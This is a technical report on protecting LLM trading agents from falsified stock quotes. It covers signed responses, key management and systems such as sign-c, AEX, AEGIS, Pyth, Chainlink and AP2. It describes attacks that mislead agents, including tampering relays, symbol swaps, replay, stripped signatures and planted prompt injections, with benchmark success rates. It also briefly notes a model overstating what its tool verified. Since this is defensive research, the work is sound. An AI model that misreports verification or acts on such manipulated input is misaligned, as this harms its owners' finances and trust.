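The theft at KLAYswap, a South Korean crypto exchange, shows how an attacker on the network can get past TLS. KLAYswap's website loaded a script, a small program that runs in the user's browser, from the technology company Kakao. On February 3, 2022, attackers announced false internet routes that sent traffic meant for Kakao's server to their own.

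The attackers obtained a valid TLS certificate for Kakao's domain, so browsers accepted the script from their fake server without a warning. Companies that issue certificates typically check whether an applicant controls a domain by contacting its server, and the hijacked routes sent this check to the attackers too. When users made transactions, the script sent their coins to the attackers.

A signature from Kakao would have exposed the false script if users' browsers had checked the signature against a public key that KLAYswap had obtained before the attack. A key downloaded during the attack would not have helped, because the attackers could have supplied their own. An attacker could redirect requests for stock quotes in the same way.

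In the September 2025 attack on npm, the main public library of reusable JavaScript code, malicious code changed data inside the user's browser after it had arrived correctly. Attackers tricked a developer into revealing his login details and published infected versions of 18 popular packages. On websites that used these versions, the code searched network traffic for crypto payment addresses and replaced them with the attackers' own similar-looking addresses. Known thefts remained small, partly because developers discovered the infected versions within hours.

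TLS could not prevent this, because the encrypted connection ended before the malicious code changed the address. A signature check inside the same web page would also have been unreliable, since the code could have replaced the address after the check. A check on a separate device, such as a hardware wallet that shows the address on its own screen, is harder to defeat. Trading agents also use public software packages, and an infected package could change a share price as easily as a payment address.

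### No public case of an intercepted stock quote

No one is publicly known to have intercepted a stock quote and used it to mislead a language-model agent. Liu and colleagues caught real relay operators changing data on its way to an agent, but the data was programming commands. In 2017, false Nasdaq stock prices reached the public, but no attacker was involved and no trades followed.

Two other reports do not fill this gap. The theft in May 2026 from Bankr, an agent that trades crypto on users' instructions, did not involve stocks. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, has described a case of "poisoning" in March 2025 but keeps the details confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account.

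The lack of a public case is weak evidence that such attacks never happen. Robinhood opened its platform to trading agents only in May 2026, and the accounts are small, so attackers have had little time and little to gain. An attack would also be hard to notice, because a small loss looks like bad luck.

Comparing saved quotes with the exchange's historical prices would show that a price was wrong, but not who had changed it. If the provider had signed its quotes, a failed signature check would show that the change happened after the provider sent the price.

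## How a signed response is made and checked

A data provider that signs its quotes must first decide which fields the signature covers, because a relay can change any other field without invalidating the signature. For a stock quote, the signed fields should include the price, previous close, ticker and venue. They should also include the time, a sequence number that rises with every quote, and a reference to the request, so that the receiver can recognise an old or misdirected answer. The reference can be a random string that the agent's software creates for each request and the provider copies into its answer.

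### Signing and checking a quote

Before signing, the provider puts the fields into a standard form. Software along the way may reorder them, add spaces or write 49.60 as 49.6. None of this changes the meaning, but all of it changes the hash. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, a proposal for signing the answers of language models, uses an existing standard that gives equivalent data the same order, spacing and number format. In that form, the ROAR quote is a single line, broken here to fit:

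```
{"previous_close":50,"price":49.6,"request":"r7Kq2x","seq":88214,
"symbol":"ROAR","time":"2026-10-06T14:31:07Z","venue":"XNAS"}
```

The provider hashes this line, signs the hash with its private key and sends the quote with the signature and a key identifier, such as "quotes-2026-10".

On the agent's side, ordinary code between the tool and the model then makes five checks:

1. The answer has a signature.
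2. The key is on a list of the provider's public keys that the software obtained in advance.
3. The signature matches the standard form of the fields that arrived.
4. The ticker and the random string are the ones the software sent in its request.
5. The time is no more than five seconds ago, and the sequence number is higher than in the last quote for this stock.

The code passes the quote to the model only if all five checks succeed. Otherwise, it withholds the quote and blocks new orders for the stock until a valid quote arrives. The model should then receive only an error message, because if it received "48.90, signature invalid", it might use the number anyway.

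### Five attacks on the ROAR quote

At 49.60, ROAR has not fallen by the 2% at which the agent's owner wants to buy, so the agent should do nothing. The table shows five ways a relay could try to trigger a purchase. HOWL is another invented stock.

| Attack | What the relay delivers | Which check fails | What happens without that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed price | The quote with 48.90 instead of 49.60 and the original signature | Signature | The agent sees a fall of 2.2% and buys |
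| Swapped symbol | A genuine signed quote for HOWL, which is down 3% | Ticker | The agent may buy ROAR because HOWL has fallen |
| Replay | A genuine ROAR quote of 48.90 from half an hour ago | Time, sequence number and request reference | The agent buys on a fall that is already over |
| Removed signature | 48.90 without a signature | Presence of a signature | The software treats the answer as an ordinary unsigned quote, and the agent buys |
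| Attacker's own key | 48.90 with a signature made with the relay's key | Key | The signature matches, and the agent buys |

The request reference alone does not prevent a relay from swapping the ticker symbol. A relay can change ROAR to HOWL in the request and leave the random string unchanged. The provider then signs a correct HOWL quote with the right reference, so the swap can be detected only by comparing the ticker in the quote with the one originally requested.

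The reference protects against replay more strictly than the five-second limit, which still lets a relay choose among recent quotes. With a reference, the relay can use only answers to the current request. It could still send that request several times and deliver the answer that suits its operator, so the provider should answer each reference only once.

With a reference, however, the provider can no longer sign a quote once and send it to all its customers. A feed that broadcasts the same messages to everyone has to rely on the time and the sequence number instead. If the provider numbers the quotes for each stock consecutively, the receiver can tell from a gap that some are missing, but only after a later quote arrives.

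An attacker can get past software that checks signatures only when they are present by removing the signature. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures* that a web message remains valid without one. In Luo and colleagues' design, the agent's software therefore records which routes must carry signatures, so that a missing one causes a visible failure. In Guan's design, the client can mark the signature as required, and a service that cannot provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

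A signature may not protect a message if the message itself names the signature method, as some formats allow. The IETF's *JWT BCP* (2020), security advice for a widely used type of signed token, describes attackers who changed the method to "none", after which some programs accepted the token without checking its signature. In another attack, they changed the method from a public-key signature to a code based on a shared secret. Some programs then used the public key as the secret, and because that key is public, anyone could compute a valid code. The agent's software should therefore specify the permitted method in its own settings.

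When someone switches off signature verification, it is hard to notice because genuine quotes still get through. Backman and colleagues recommend testing with invalid signatures too, and the five altered quotes in the table would make a good test set. They also warn that repeated verification failures can lead operators to switch off the check to get their systems working again. An attacker can cause such failures by damaging signatures.

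### Why the model should not do the checking

Verifying a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers. With Ed25519, the method Guan requires every implementation to support, these numbers have up to 77 digits. A language model generates text, so it can write "signature valid" without doing the calculation. An attacker can also add a sentence to the answer stating that the provider has already verified the price.

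A verification tool would calculate correctly, but the model could still fail to call it or misinterpret the result. In the AgentAbstain case, the model overstated what its tool had verified. If the checking code runs automatically on every answer, the model cannot skip it.

### Protecting the price between the check and the order

An answer can pass the check and the agent can still act on a different number if the checking code and the agent's program read the answer differently. Suppose a relay adds a second price field, so the answer contains both "price":48.90 and "price":49.60. Some programs keep the first of two fields with the same name, and others keep the last. If the checking code keeps the last, it finds the signed price of 49.60 and accepts the answer. If the agent's program then rereads the answer, with both fields still in it, and keeps the first, the model receives 48.90.

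Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015) warn in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* that attackers may be able to exploit duplicate names, and Guan's design accepts only data without them. The checking code should also reject data that contains duplicate names, and it should pass on the values it has verified so that no other program has to read the original answer.

If the agent reaches the model through a relay, the relay can also change the price before the model receives it. Luo and colleagues' defence signs the agent's requests and verifies the model's answers, but it works only if the company that runs the model cooperates. Without that cooperation, ordinary code can still limit the damage by keeping the verified quote and comparing every order with it.

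For example, the code could reject any purchase order with a limit more than 0.5% above the verified price. If the verified price is $100 and a relay shows the model $150, the code blocks the $150 limit order that caused the $2,000 loss in the earlier example. The highest limit it allows is $100.50, so a purchase of 60 shares could cost at most $30 too much.

This comparison does not stop every unwanted trade. If the relay shows the model 48.90 instead of 49.60, the agent may buy ROAR at a fair price on a day when its owner did not want to buy. The code could block this purchase only if it also contained the owner's 2% rule.

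### TLS, shared secrets and signatures

Mutual TLS is often recommended for connections between agents and services. It requires the client to prove its identity with a certificate, as well as the server, which is the only one that does so in ordinary TLS. The provider therefore knows who is connecting, but if that client is a relay, it can still change the quote before sending it on.

An HMAC is a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the code and compares the result with the code it received. A relay without the key cannot forge the code. But any receiver that can check a code can also create one, as Backman and colleagues explain, so an attacker who breaks into the receiver can impersonate the sender.

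| Method | Who can change or forge a quote | Who can verify it | Can the agent's owner prove later what the provider sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | The provider and every relay or server where a connection ends | The receiver at the end of each connection, for that connection only | No |
| Mutual TLS | The same | The same, and the provider can also identify its direct client | No |
| HMAC | Anyone with the shared key, including the customer | Anyone with the shared key | No, the customer could have created the code |
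| Public-key signature | Only someone with the private key | Anyone with the public key | Yes, if the key was the provider's and nobody had stolen it |

If an MCP server uses the customer's secret HMAC key to request prices, it can also forge the HMAC on the response. A public-key signature avoids this problem because the server needs only the public key to check a quote.

The last column matters when the provider makes a mistake. If it signs a quote of $150 for a stock worth $100, the agent's owner can show the saved quote to a broker or a court. With an HMAC, the provider could claim that the owner made up the quote.

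Backman and colleagues use the word "signature" for both methods. A provider that advertises "HTTP message signatures" may therefore be using a shared secret, and the owner has to check which method it uses.

### What the published standards cover

Backman and colleagues' standard, RFC 9421, defines how to sign parts of a message sent over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most data services use. The signer and the receiver each build a text that lists the covered parts and their values. For the ROAR quote, it could look like this, with the last entry broken into three lines:

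```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:HASH-OF-THE-BODY:
"@query";req: ?symbol=ROAR
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@query";req)
;created=1791297067;expires=1791297072
;nonce="r7Kq2x";keyid="quotes-2026-10"
```

Status 200 means the request succeeded. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature expires five seconds after the provider creates it. The nonce is the random string from the request. The standard has no setting for a sequence number, so the provider has to put it in the body, the part of the message that contains the quote.

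The marker "req" means that a value comes from the request. The provider takes the value from the request it received, and the agent's software takes it from the request it sent. If a relay changed ROAR to HOWL on the way, the two values differ and the check fails.

This works when the ticker is part of the web address, as it is here. An MCP tool call over HTTP puts the ticker in the request body, and the provider's signature can cover that body only if the client sent a hash of it. The client also has to keep its original request until it has checked the response.

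When a request is signed, the provider's signature on its response should still cover the request's fields directly. Backman and colleagues advise against covering only the request's signature, because an attacker can replace the request with a different one and construct a key under which the old signature is valid for the new request.

Under RFC 9421, the provider signs the body indirectly, by signing a field called Content-Digest that contains a hash of the body. *Digest Fields* (RFC 9530), by Polli and Pardue, defines this field. An attacker can delete or replace an unsigned hash, so the provider's signature has to cover the field.

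The receiver then has to check that the signature matches the field and that the hash in the field matches the body. If it skips the second check, a relay can write 48.90 in the body and leave the old hash in place, and the signature will still be valid.

An RFC 9421 signature applies to one HTTP message. This is a problem when an MCP server sits between the provider and the agent, because the server extracts the data from the provider's message and puts it into a new one. Luo and colleagues rejected the standard for their own defence because its signatures break when a relay harmlessly reformats the data, and because a relay can remove them unnoticed.

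JSON Web Signature, which Jones and colleagues define in RFC 7515, is easier to pass along. It packs everything into one string with three parts:

header.payload.signature

The payload would be the quote. The header names the signature method and can identify the key, and the signature covers both header and payload. An MCP server can copy the signed string into its answer as plain text, and the agent's software can check it there. If the server also adds a readable copy of the price, the software must ignore that copy and use the price in the signed string.

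The header can also contain the public key or a web address for downloading it. The receiver still has to confirm that the key belongs to the provider, because an attacker can put their own key or address in the header.

Jones and colleagues leave replay protection to the application. They suggest including a unique identifier in each message and having the receiver check that the identifier is new.

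None of the three standards specifies what a price quote must contain. RFC 9421 requires every application to define which parts the signature covers, how receivers get the key and which signature methods they accept. Two providers can therefore both follow RFC 9421 even if only one of them signs the ticker.

RFC 9421 also allows several signatures on one message. A company that resells prices could keep the exchange's signature and add its own, provided it passes on the signed parts unchanged. A relay can add a signature too, so the agent's software should accept only signatures from the expected companies. It should also ignore invalid extra signatures, because otherwise a relay could block genuine quotes by adding one.

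### Signing in MCP

According to *sigil-protocol*, the specification of a security add-on, MCP versions up to June 18, 2025 had no built-in way to sign message content. Later versions appear not to have added one, since proposals from August 2026 would still add signatures from outside the protocol.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) is one of these. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the IETF, the organisation that publishes internet standards, and that has no official status unless the IETF adopts it. Sharif published the first version in March and revised it on August 21. The revised version expires in February 2027. The proposal wraps each MCP message in a signed envelope with protection against replay. It also signs tool descriptions so that an agent can detect changes to them.

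Such an envelope would stop a relay between the agent and the MCP server from changing a price, but it would not stop a dishonest server from doing so, because the server signs its own messages. A server that changed 49.60 to 48.90 would still produce a valid envelope, so the provider's own signature has to be inside it.

Two other drafts have similar limits. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) describes a checkpoint for MCP traffic that includes message signing and scanning of tool responses. If the checkpoint does the signing, its signature covers whatever price it received, even if that price is false. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes signed records of whether a system allowed an agent to use a tool. Such a record can prove that an agent had permission to request a ROAR quote, but not what price came back.

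General security guidance, such as *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* from the US research organisation RAND, does not explain how to sign a tool's answer. The RAND document's principles include keeping messages unaltered in transit, but the products it lists mostly manage identities, encrypt connections, store passwords and keys, or monitor data quality. Its closest advice is to check AI models with hashes and signatures. A company could follow all of this guidance and still accept an altered price from a relay.

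### Managing the keys

The agent's software has to get the provider's public key by a route that the attacker does not control. It usually downloads the key from the provider's website over TLS, without going through the relay, and stores it before the first trade. Even this download can be compromised, since the KLAYswap attackers obtained a valid TLS certificate for a server that was not theirs. Comparing the key with a second copy, such as one included in the provider's software package, makes such an attack harder.

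Providers should replace their keys regularly. A provider that signs with "quotes-2026-10" in October could publish "quotes-2026-11" a week before first using it. Software that updates its key list every day would have the new key in time, and the key identifier in each quote shows which key to use. Because quotes are valid for only a few seconds, the software can stop accepting the October key for live prices almost immediately after the switch. It should keep the old public key to check saved quotes.

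A thief with the private key still needs a way to deliver forged quotes, for example by controlling a relay. If the provider discovers the theft after three hours and agents update their key lists every hour, forged quotes can pass the check for up to four hours. If nobody notices the theft, changing the key monthly limits that period to about a month, and changing it daily limits it to about a day, provided the thief cannot also steal the next key.

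If a key is stolen, the provider has to withdraw it, but a relay may block the announcement. The key list therefore needs its own expiry date. If the software rejects any list more than a day old, an agent whose updates are blocked will stop trading instead of trusting the stolen key indefinitely. The provider should sign the list with a second private key that it keeps offline, so someone who steals the key for quotes cannot issue a new list.

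Theft also weakens old quotes as evidence, because the thief can put any date on a forged one. The owner of a saved quote would then need an independent record showing that it existed before the theft.

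## Tests and working systems that sign responses or prices

Luo and colleagues proposed sign-c, a defence against dishonest relays between an agent and its model, and tested it on a widely used relay program. Other working systems sign prices, payments or permissions, but few serve ordinary stock-trading agents.

### How sign-c works

sign-c adds a program at each end of the connection. Next to the model, a gateway signs the model's answers. On the agent's machine, a local program verifies each answer before the agent acts on it. The local program also signs the agent's outgoing requests, which carry the tool outputs the model is about to read.

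For each exchange, the gateway signs a short record:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s and t identify the session and the turn, q is the request, and c is the part of the answer that the agent will carry out. H is a hash function, and κ reduces a message to a standard form. For an answer, this form contains the reason the model stopped writing and the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments. If a relay changes an order from 60 shares to 600, the arguments change and the signature no longer matches. The relay also cannot reuse a signed order from earlier in the day, because the record includes the turn and the request.

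sign-c's standard form, like the one for the ROAR quote, survives harmless reformatting that would break a signature over the raw bytes. But it also leaves out whole fields, including the model's explanations and the token counts. In a test on 439 pairs of original and altered answers, a signature that also covered the explanations led to the rejection of every reformatted answer. One that did not reach the tool calls missed every alteration.

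Leaving the explanations unsigned matters when a person approves each trade. A relay cannot change the signed order, but it can rewrite the model's reasons for it, for example by adding that ROAR has fallen 2.2%. The owner should therefore check such claims against verified data before approving.

The local program has a list of routes whose responses must be signed, with the key for each route. It downloads the list directly from the provider or receives it in a signed installation package, so the relay never handles it. If the relay removes the signature, forges one or switches to a model without the right key, the check fails. The relay can still withhold the answer, but the local program will detect this.

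### The attack and the results

Luo and colleagues first measured what a dishonest relay can do without this protection. Their relay let the model answer normally, changed one field, and had the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which gives agents tasks in ten professional roles.

The relay misdirected the agents on 89.1% of the tasks. Commands planted in the prompt misdirected them on 42.6%, and commands planted in tool outputs on 28.1%. The researchers point out that these rates are not directly comparable, because a planted command works only if the model follows it, whereas the relay changes the answer after the model has finished.

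The test closest to finance was the banking part of AgentDojo, another agent benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, the relay's attack succeeded in 81% of banking cases, compared with 15% for the strongest attack without a relay. In separate tests on programming tasks, the best filter for suspicious content flagged only 30% of the altered programs in one set and 9% in another.

With sign-c on, the local program rejected every altered answer. It did not reject any of 694 unaltered AgentDojo answers, or any of the unaltered versions of 411 programming answers. Zero false rejections in 694 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean nearly one false rejection a day at 200 answers a day.

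The added delay was 2.97 milliseconds at the median, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model took to answer. The percentage is small mainly because the model is slow. The same delay would add about 6% to the wait for a price quote that takes 50 milliseconds to arrive.

The test conditions limit these results in three ways:

- **The signer:** The researchers ran the gateway themselves, so no model provider signed anything. A provider's own signer would do the same calculations.
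- **The reformatting:** The harmless changes covered field order and spacing. They did not include answers that arrive in pieces, or conversion from one provider's format to another's, which some relays perform as part of their service.
- **The type of agent:** The standard form covers structured tool calls. An agent that runs code taken from the model's free text needs an extended version. This may apply to ContestTrade and FinRobot, the two published trading designs that run code the model has written.

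### When every signature is valid and the price is false

sign-c protects only the path between the local program and the gateway. Suppose a dishonest MCP server returns 48.90 for ROAR instead of 49.60. The agent's software puts 48.90 into the request, and the local program signs it. The gateway verifies that signature, the model sees a fall of 2.2% and orders the stock, and the gateway signs the order. Every check succeeds, although the price was false before any of them began. As with a signed MCP envelope, only the data provider's own signature on the quote would expose the change.

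The request signature may not be enough to protect a true price on its way to the model. Luo and colleagues define the standard form by its tool calls and the reason for stopping, and they do not list tool outputs among its fields. A developer who relies on the signature to protect prices should confirm that it covers tool outputs. The optional encryption in sign-c gives broader protection because it hides the whole message body from the relay and detects any change to it. It also prevents the relay's operator from reading the agent's balance and choosing the best moment for a false price.

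### AEX and relays in protected hardware

In Guan's AEX, the signature links a complete answer to the request that produced it. The signer can be the model provider or a gateway the user trusts. In the strictest setting, the signature covers the entire request, including any prices in it.

AEX also allows for intermediaries that change messages with the user's permission. Suppose a company's gateway adds "never buy more than 50 shares" to every request. The gateway signs a receipt that links the hashes of the original and changed requests. The agent's software can then distinguish this change from an unauthorised one, although the receipt does not show that the added rule is sensible.

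Many models send their answers in pieces, and AEX chains the hashes of these pieces together:

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is the hash of piece i and its position, and ‖ joins the two values. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the signer signs. A trading agent should wait for that signature before it places an order, because an incomplete answer might be missing a correction or limit that comes later.

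Guan measured a median verification time of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and just under 1 millisecond for one with two signed changes to the request. A simulator on the same computer replaced the model, so these times exclude delays between real services.

Both sign-c and AEX depend on a trusted signer near the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a relay that works without one. AEGIS handles unencrypted text only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

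The hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the program in the enclave. The user's software compares this hash with that of a published program the user trusts, and sends requests only after the two match. The enclave program forwards messages unchanged and connects only to a fixed list of model providers. Billing and account management run outside the enclave.

The matching hash identifies the program but does not prove that it is trustworthy, so someone has to review the code. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles messages to 851 lines. In a small test of whether AI tools could help with the review, they planted ten flaws. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a flaw in the correct version.

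AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. Opening a protected session took another 12 milliseconds.

| | sign-c | AEX | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The gateway signed these tool calls for this request | A trusted signer linked this answer to this request | A known program passed the messages on unchanged |
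| Who has to adopt it | The model provider | The model provider or a trusted gateway | The relay's operator |
| Whom the user must still trust | The gateway and the source of its public key | The signer and every intermediary allowed to make changes | The hardware maker, the reviewers of the code and the companies that issue TLS certificates |
| Whether a saved answer can serve as evidence later | Yes, for the tool calls | Yes | No, the protection applies to the live connection |

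AEGIS would be the easiest for an owner to use with today's model providers, because the provider sees only an ordinary request. But its operator can still block messages and observe their size and timing. The design also assumes that nobody can extract data from the enclave through physical attacks or processor flaws, and researchers have broken other enclave systems in these ways.

An enclave could in principle also protect an MCP server that delivers prices, but the server would be harder to review because it has to repackage a provider's answer instead of passing it on unchanged. Using a broader count than the one above, Xie and colleagues found 1,236 lines of code in AEGIS and 10,434 in the closest open-source gateway, which changes messages inside its enclave.

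### Signed stock prices from Pyth and Chainlink

Price oracles already sign prices for US stocks. A program on a blockchain cannot open a TLS connection to an exchange, so someone else has to deliver the price, and the signature lets the program check that they have not changed it. A trading agent behind an untrusted relay needs the same check.

Pyth Pro, a service of the oracle provider Pyth Network, collects prices from trading firms and exchanges. Pyth Network says more than 125 institutions contribute, including Jane Street and Cboe. According to its *How Pyth Pro Works*, the company Douro Labs runs the servers that receive the prices and check that they are plausible, and other servers then compute the median and produce the messages for customers.

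Pyth's signature covers the median, and contributors do not have to sign the prices they send. If five contributors report 48.90, 49.58, 49.60, 49.61 and 49.62, the median is 49.60, and the one low price has no effect. But someone who controlled the servers that compute the median could publish a false price with a valid signature.

Pyth Network's customers can receive updates at intervals from one millisecond to one second. Its *Payload Reference* lists three signed formats for use on blockchains and an unsigned one for everything else, including "backend services". The unsigned format is the one meant for an agent that trades through an ordinary stockbroker. The agent's developer can still request the Solana blockchain format, which has Ed25519 signatures that ordinary code can verify.

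Two details of these messages could defeat a careless check:

- **Two copies of the price:** An update can contain a readable copy of the price next to the signed data. As with a signed string that an MCP server passes on, the agent's software must ignore the readable copy.
- **Two times:** When a market is closed, Pyth repeats the last available price in new messages. If ROAR closed at 49.60 on Friday, a message from Saturday has Saturday's time but Friday's price. A separate field gives the time of the price itself. The developer has to request this field and apply the five-second limit to it.

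Chainlink is another oracle provider. In its DataLink service, the company that owns the data only has to offer an API. Several independent computers fetch the data separately and agree on a value, as Chainlink's *DataLink Architecture (Pull Delivery)* explains. A fault on one computer's connection is therefore unlikely to change the result, but an error at the source can reach all of them. In the related Data Streams service, the network of computers signs each report, and customers fetch it through an API or a live connection.

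For each US stock, Chainlink publishes separate streams for regular, extended and overnight trading. According to Chainlink's *24/5 US Equities User Guide*, the price typically jumps by 1–2% when a customer switches from one stream to another. Such a jump could trigger the instruction to buy ROAR after a 2% fall, even though both prices are genuine. The agent's software should therefore check each report's stream as well as its stock.

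The guide's sample code fetches a report, decodes it and returns the price, with no visible step that verifies the signature. It also accepts prices up to five minutes old. Chainlink describes the code as illustrative, but a developer who copied it unchanged would receive signed prices without verifying the signatures.

| | Pyth Pro | Chainlink Data Streams |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Pyth's own service | A network of independent computers |
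| What the stock price is | The median of contributors' prices | An agreed midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices |
| How customers receive it | Live updates every millisecond to every second, or on request | A live connection, or on request |
| How a blockchain program verifies it | It calls Pyth's verification program | It calls Chainlink's verification program and pays a fee |
| Some published prices | For crypto data, free with updates every second, or $5,000 a month with updates every millisecond | $0.35 for each report verified on a blockchain, as of mid-2025 |

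These prices suit businesses better than small accounts. At $0.35 each, verifying 200 reports a day would cost $70 a day, or about 7% of the average Robinhood agentic account. Ordinary code outside the blockchain could in principle check the signatures without this fee, but the developer would need a reliable source for the network's current public keys.

Even on a blockchain, a program can use a price without verifying it. Pyth Network's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how to extract a price without verification but strongly advises against using such a price on a blockchain. Robinhood's *Data Streams*, a page for developers on the broker's own blockchain, tells them to verify Chainlink's reports before they execute a transaction. That instruction does not apply to the quote tool that Robinhood's trading agents call.

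Neither oracle's price is an offer to trade. An agent that sees a signed midpoint of 49.60 might have to pay 49.65 to buy the stock. A signed oracle price is therefore more useful for checking a broker's quote than for replacing it.

### Message signing in open banking

Open banking shows that banks can sign individual messages on a large scale. It lets customers give other companies access to their bank accounts, for example to let a budgeting app read transactions or a shop request a payment. In the UK system, the app signs a payment request and the bank signs its response. Each signature follows the JSON Web Signature standard and is sent in a separate header, so the message keeps its normal format.

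A central directory lists the participating companies and their keys, so an app can look up a bank's key without relying on whoever delivered the message. A single data provider would have to arrange this on its own. Regulators and the scheme's operator decide who may join, whereas a public standard such as RFC 9421 has no such admission process.

The UK's signing rules concentrate on payments rather than on the balances and transactions that apps read. A signed payment response would not have prevented the false account data in TradeTrap, where an agent kept selling shares it no longer owned. To prevent that, the broker would have had to sign the list of holdings, and the agent's software would have had to check the signature each time it read the list.

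### Proving what a website sent without its signature

TLSNotary and DECO offer another approach when the data provider signs nothing. An ordinary TLS connection gives outsiders no proof of what the provider sent because, as with an HMAC, both ends hold the same secret keys.

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, and DECO, which researchers at Cornell published in 2020, change this by splitting the customer's keys between two parties. The prover fetches the data, and the verifier wants assurance about it. The website sees a normal connection and needs no new software. The exchange works as follows:

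1. The prover and the verifier open the TLS connection together. Each holds only part of the customer's keys, so neither can forge an answer alone.
2. The website sends its encrypted answer. The prover commits to this answer, usually by sending the verifier a hash, before it learns the verifier's part of the keys.
3. The verifier releases its part. The prover can now read the answer but can no longer replace it.
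4. The prover reveals the price, or proves a statement about it, and can keep passwords and other private fields hidden.

In a trading system, the MCP server could be the prover and the agent's software the verifier. A dishonest server could then no longer change 49.60 to 48.90. If the agent's software connects directly to the provider over TLS, it already has this assurance, so it gains nothing from the protocol.

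The agent's software can also leave the verifier's role to a third party, called a notary, and check the notary's signature afterwards. It then has to trust that the notary did not collude with the MCP server, because together they would hold all the customer's keys and could invent an answer.

Speed is the main obstacle. The two parties must do part of the encryption together without showing each other their keys, which typically takes seconds per request. Longer answers and slower network connections between the parties add to the time. Checking a signature, by comparison, takes less than a millisecond. If a proof takes several seconds, a quote could pass its five-second limit before the proof arrives. The method is more practical for facts that change slowly, such as yesterday's closing price or an account's holdings at the end of the day.

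### Signed permission to pay

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The user signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. This signature can be used to check what the user authorised, not where a price came from. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and therefore treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

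The protocol uses two kinds of mandate. An open mandate sets limits in advance and names the agent's public key. A closed mandate approves one purchase, and the agent signs it with the matching private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open one, so an attacker cannot attach it to an open mandate with looser limits. The companies that process the payment check the amount and the recipient against the user's limits.

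A similar mandate for shares might allow an agent to spend up to $3,000 on ROAR at no more than $50 per share. As with comparing orders with a verified price, the broker would reject a $150 limit order but not a purchase at $49.60 that the owner wanted only after a 2% fall.

AP2 also requires a merchant to sign its offer, and this signature guarantees more than one on a stock quote. The merchant sets the price and will sell at it, so a customer with a signed offer of $40 for a pair of shoes pays $40. A stock-data provider only reports what other people are offering.

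A limit in a mandate can also fail if the agent uses the mandate more than once. With an open mandate for $3,000, a manipulated agent could approve three purchases of $3,000 each. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to approve overlapping purchases, and payment companies may reject them but do not have to. A broker that adopted mandates would need to keep a running total of spending to enforce an overall limit.

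### Why few stock-data providers sign

Most signed stock prices appear to come from blockchain oracles, not from exchanges or brokers. The explanations below are inferences from how these services work and what they sell, not statements by the stock-data providers.

Lack of demand is probably the most important reason. A customer who connects directly to a data provider over TLS gains little from a signature unless they need evidence later. Oracles sign because their customers' programs cannot make that connection. Pyth Network offers unsigned messages for customers who do not use a blockchain, which suggests many of them see no need for a signature. Trading agents that get data through relays or outside MCP servers have a need for signatures that earlier customers did not have, but these agents are new and most of their accounts are small.

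Speed is a lesser obstacle to signing prices. Luo and colleagues measured a median of 57 microseconds to create an Ed25519 signature, so one processor core could sign about 17,500 quotes a second. That is more than enough for a service that answers individual requests from agents, but a feed that carries every change in every stock would need many cores or one signature for each batch of quotes. A 64-byte signature would also lengthen the 126-byte ROAR quote by about half. Firms that compete over microseconds would probably refuse the delay, but a provider could keep an unsigned feed for them.

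Signature calculations take little computing power, so most of a provider's work would be managing its keys and helping customers whose checks fail. A mistake during a key change could make every customer's software reject genuine prices at once.

Licensing may also discourage signing, because exchanges and data companies earn money by controlling who may use and redistribute their prices. FX News Group's *Pyth Network introduces Pyth Pro X* reports Pyth's complaint that most exchanges rely on restrictive licences, and Pyth Network's *Real-Time Market Data for Every Asset Class* advertises "zero licensing fees". These are a seller's claims about its competitors. Still, a signature would make an unauthorised copy of a quote as trustworthy as the original, which could make unlicensed resale more attractive. A licence can forbid resale whether or not the quote is signed, so this concern is unlikely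 to be decisive.

Signing could increase or reduce a provider's liability. A signed quote gives a customer who loses money on a wrong price strong evidence against the provider. Providers already try to limit their responsibility. Chainlink, for example, makes developers responsible for choosing a suitable feed and ensuring that it performs as they expect. But a signature can also protect a provider from blame for someone else's mistake. In the dispute over the false prices of July 2017, signed messages with a label for test data would have shown whether Nasdaq had marked the prices as a test before the other companies displayed them.

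## What protects the agent when a validly signed price is wrong

A validly signed price can still be bad to trade on, for example when it is a real price that lasts only a few minutes on one exchange. Some of the best-documented losses from such prices come from crypto lending, where programs act on a price automatically and public blockchains record the result.

### A price spike on one exchange

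Compound is a lending service run by programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers deposit collateral worth more than their loan. If the loan grows too large relative to the collateral, anyone may repay part of it and take some of the collateral at a discount, which is called a liquidation. On November 26, 2020, the price of DAI, a token designed to trade at $1, rose to $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro, which made every DAI loan on Compound look up to 30% larger.

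Coinbase had signed the price. A forum post by OpenZeppelin, a security company, names Coinbase Pro as the source that signed Compound's prices, and The Block's *Coinbase launches a price oracle as it widens its focus on DeFi* (2020) reports that Coinbase introduced its signed feed that April.

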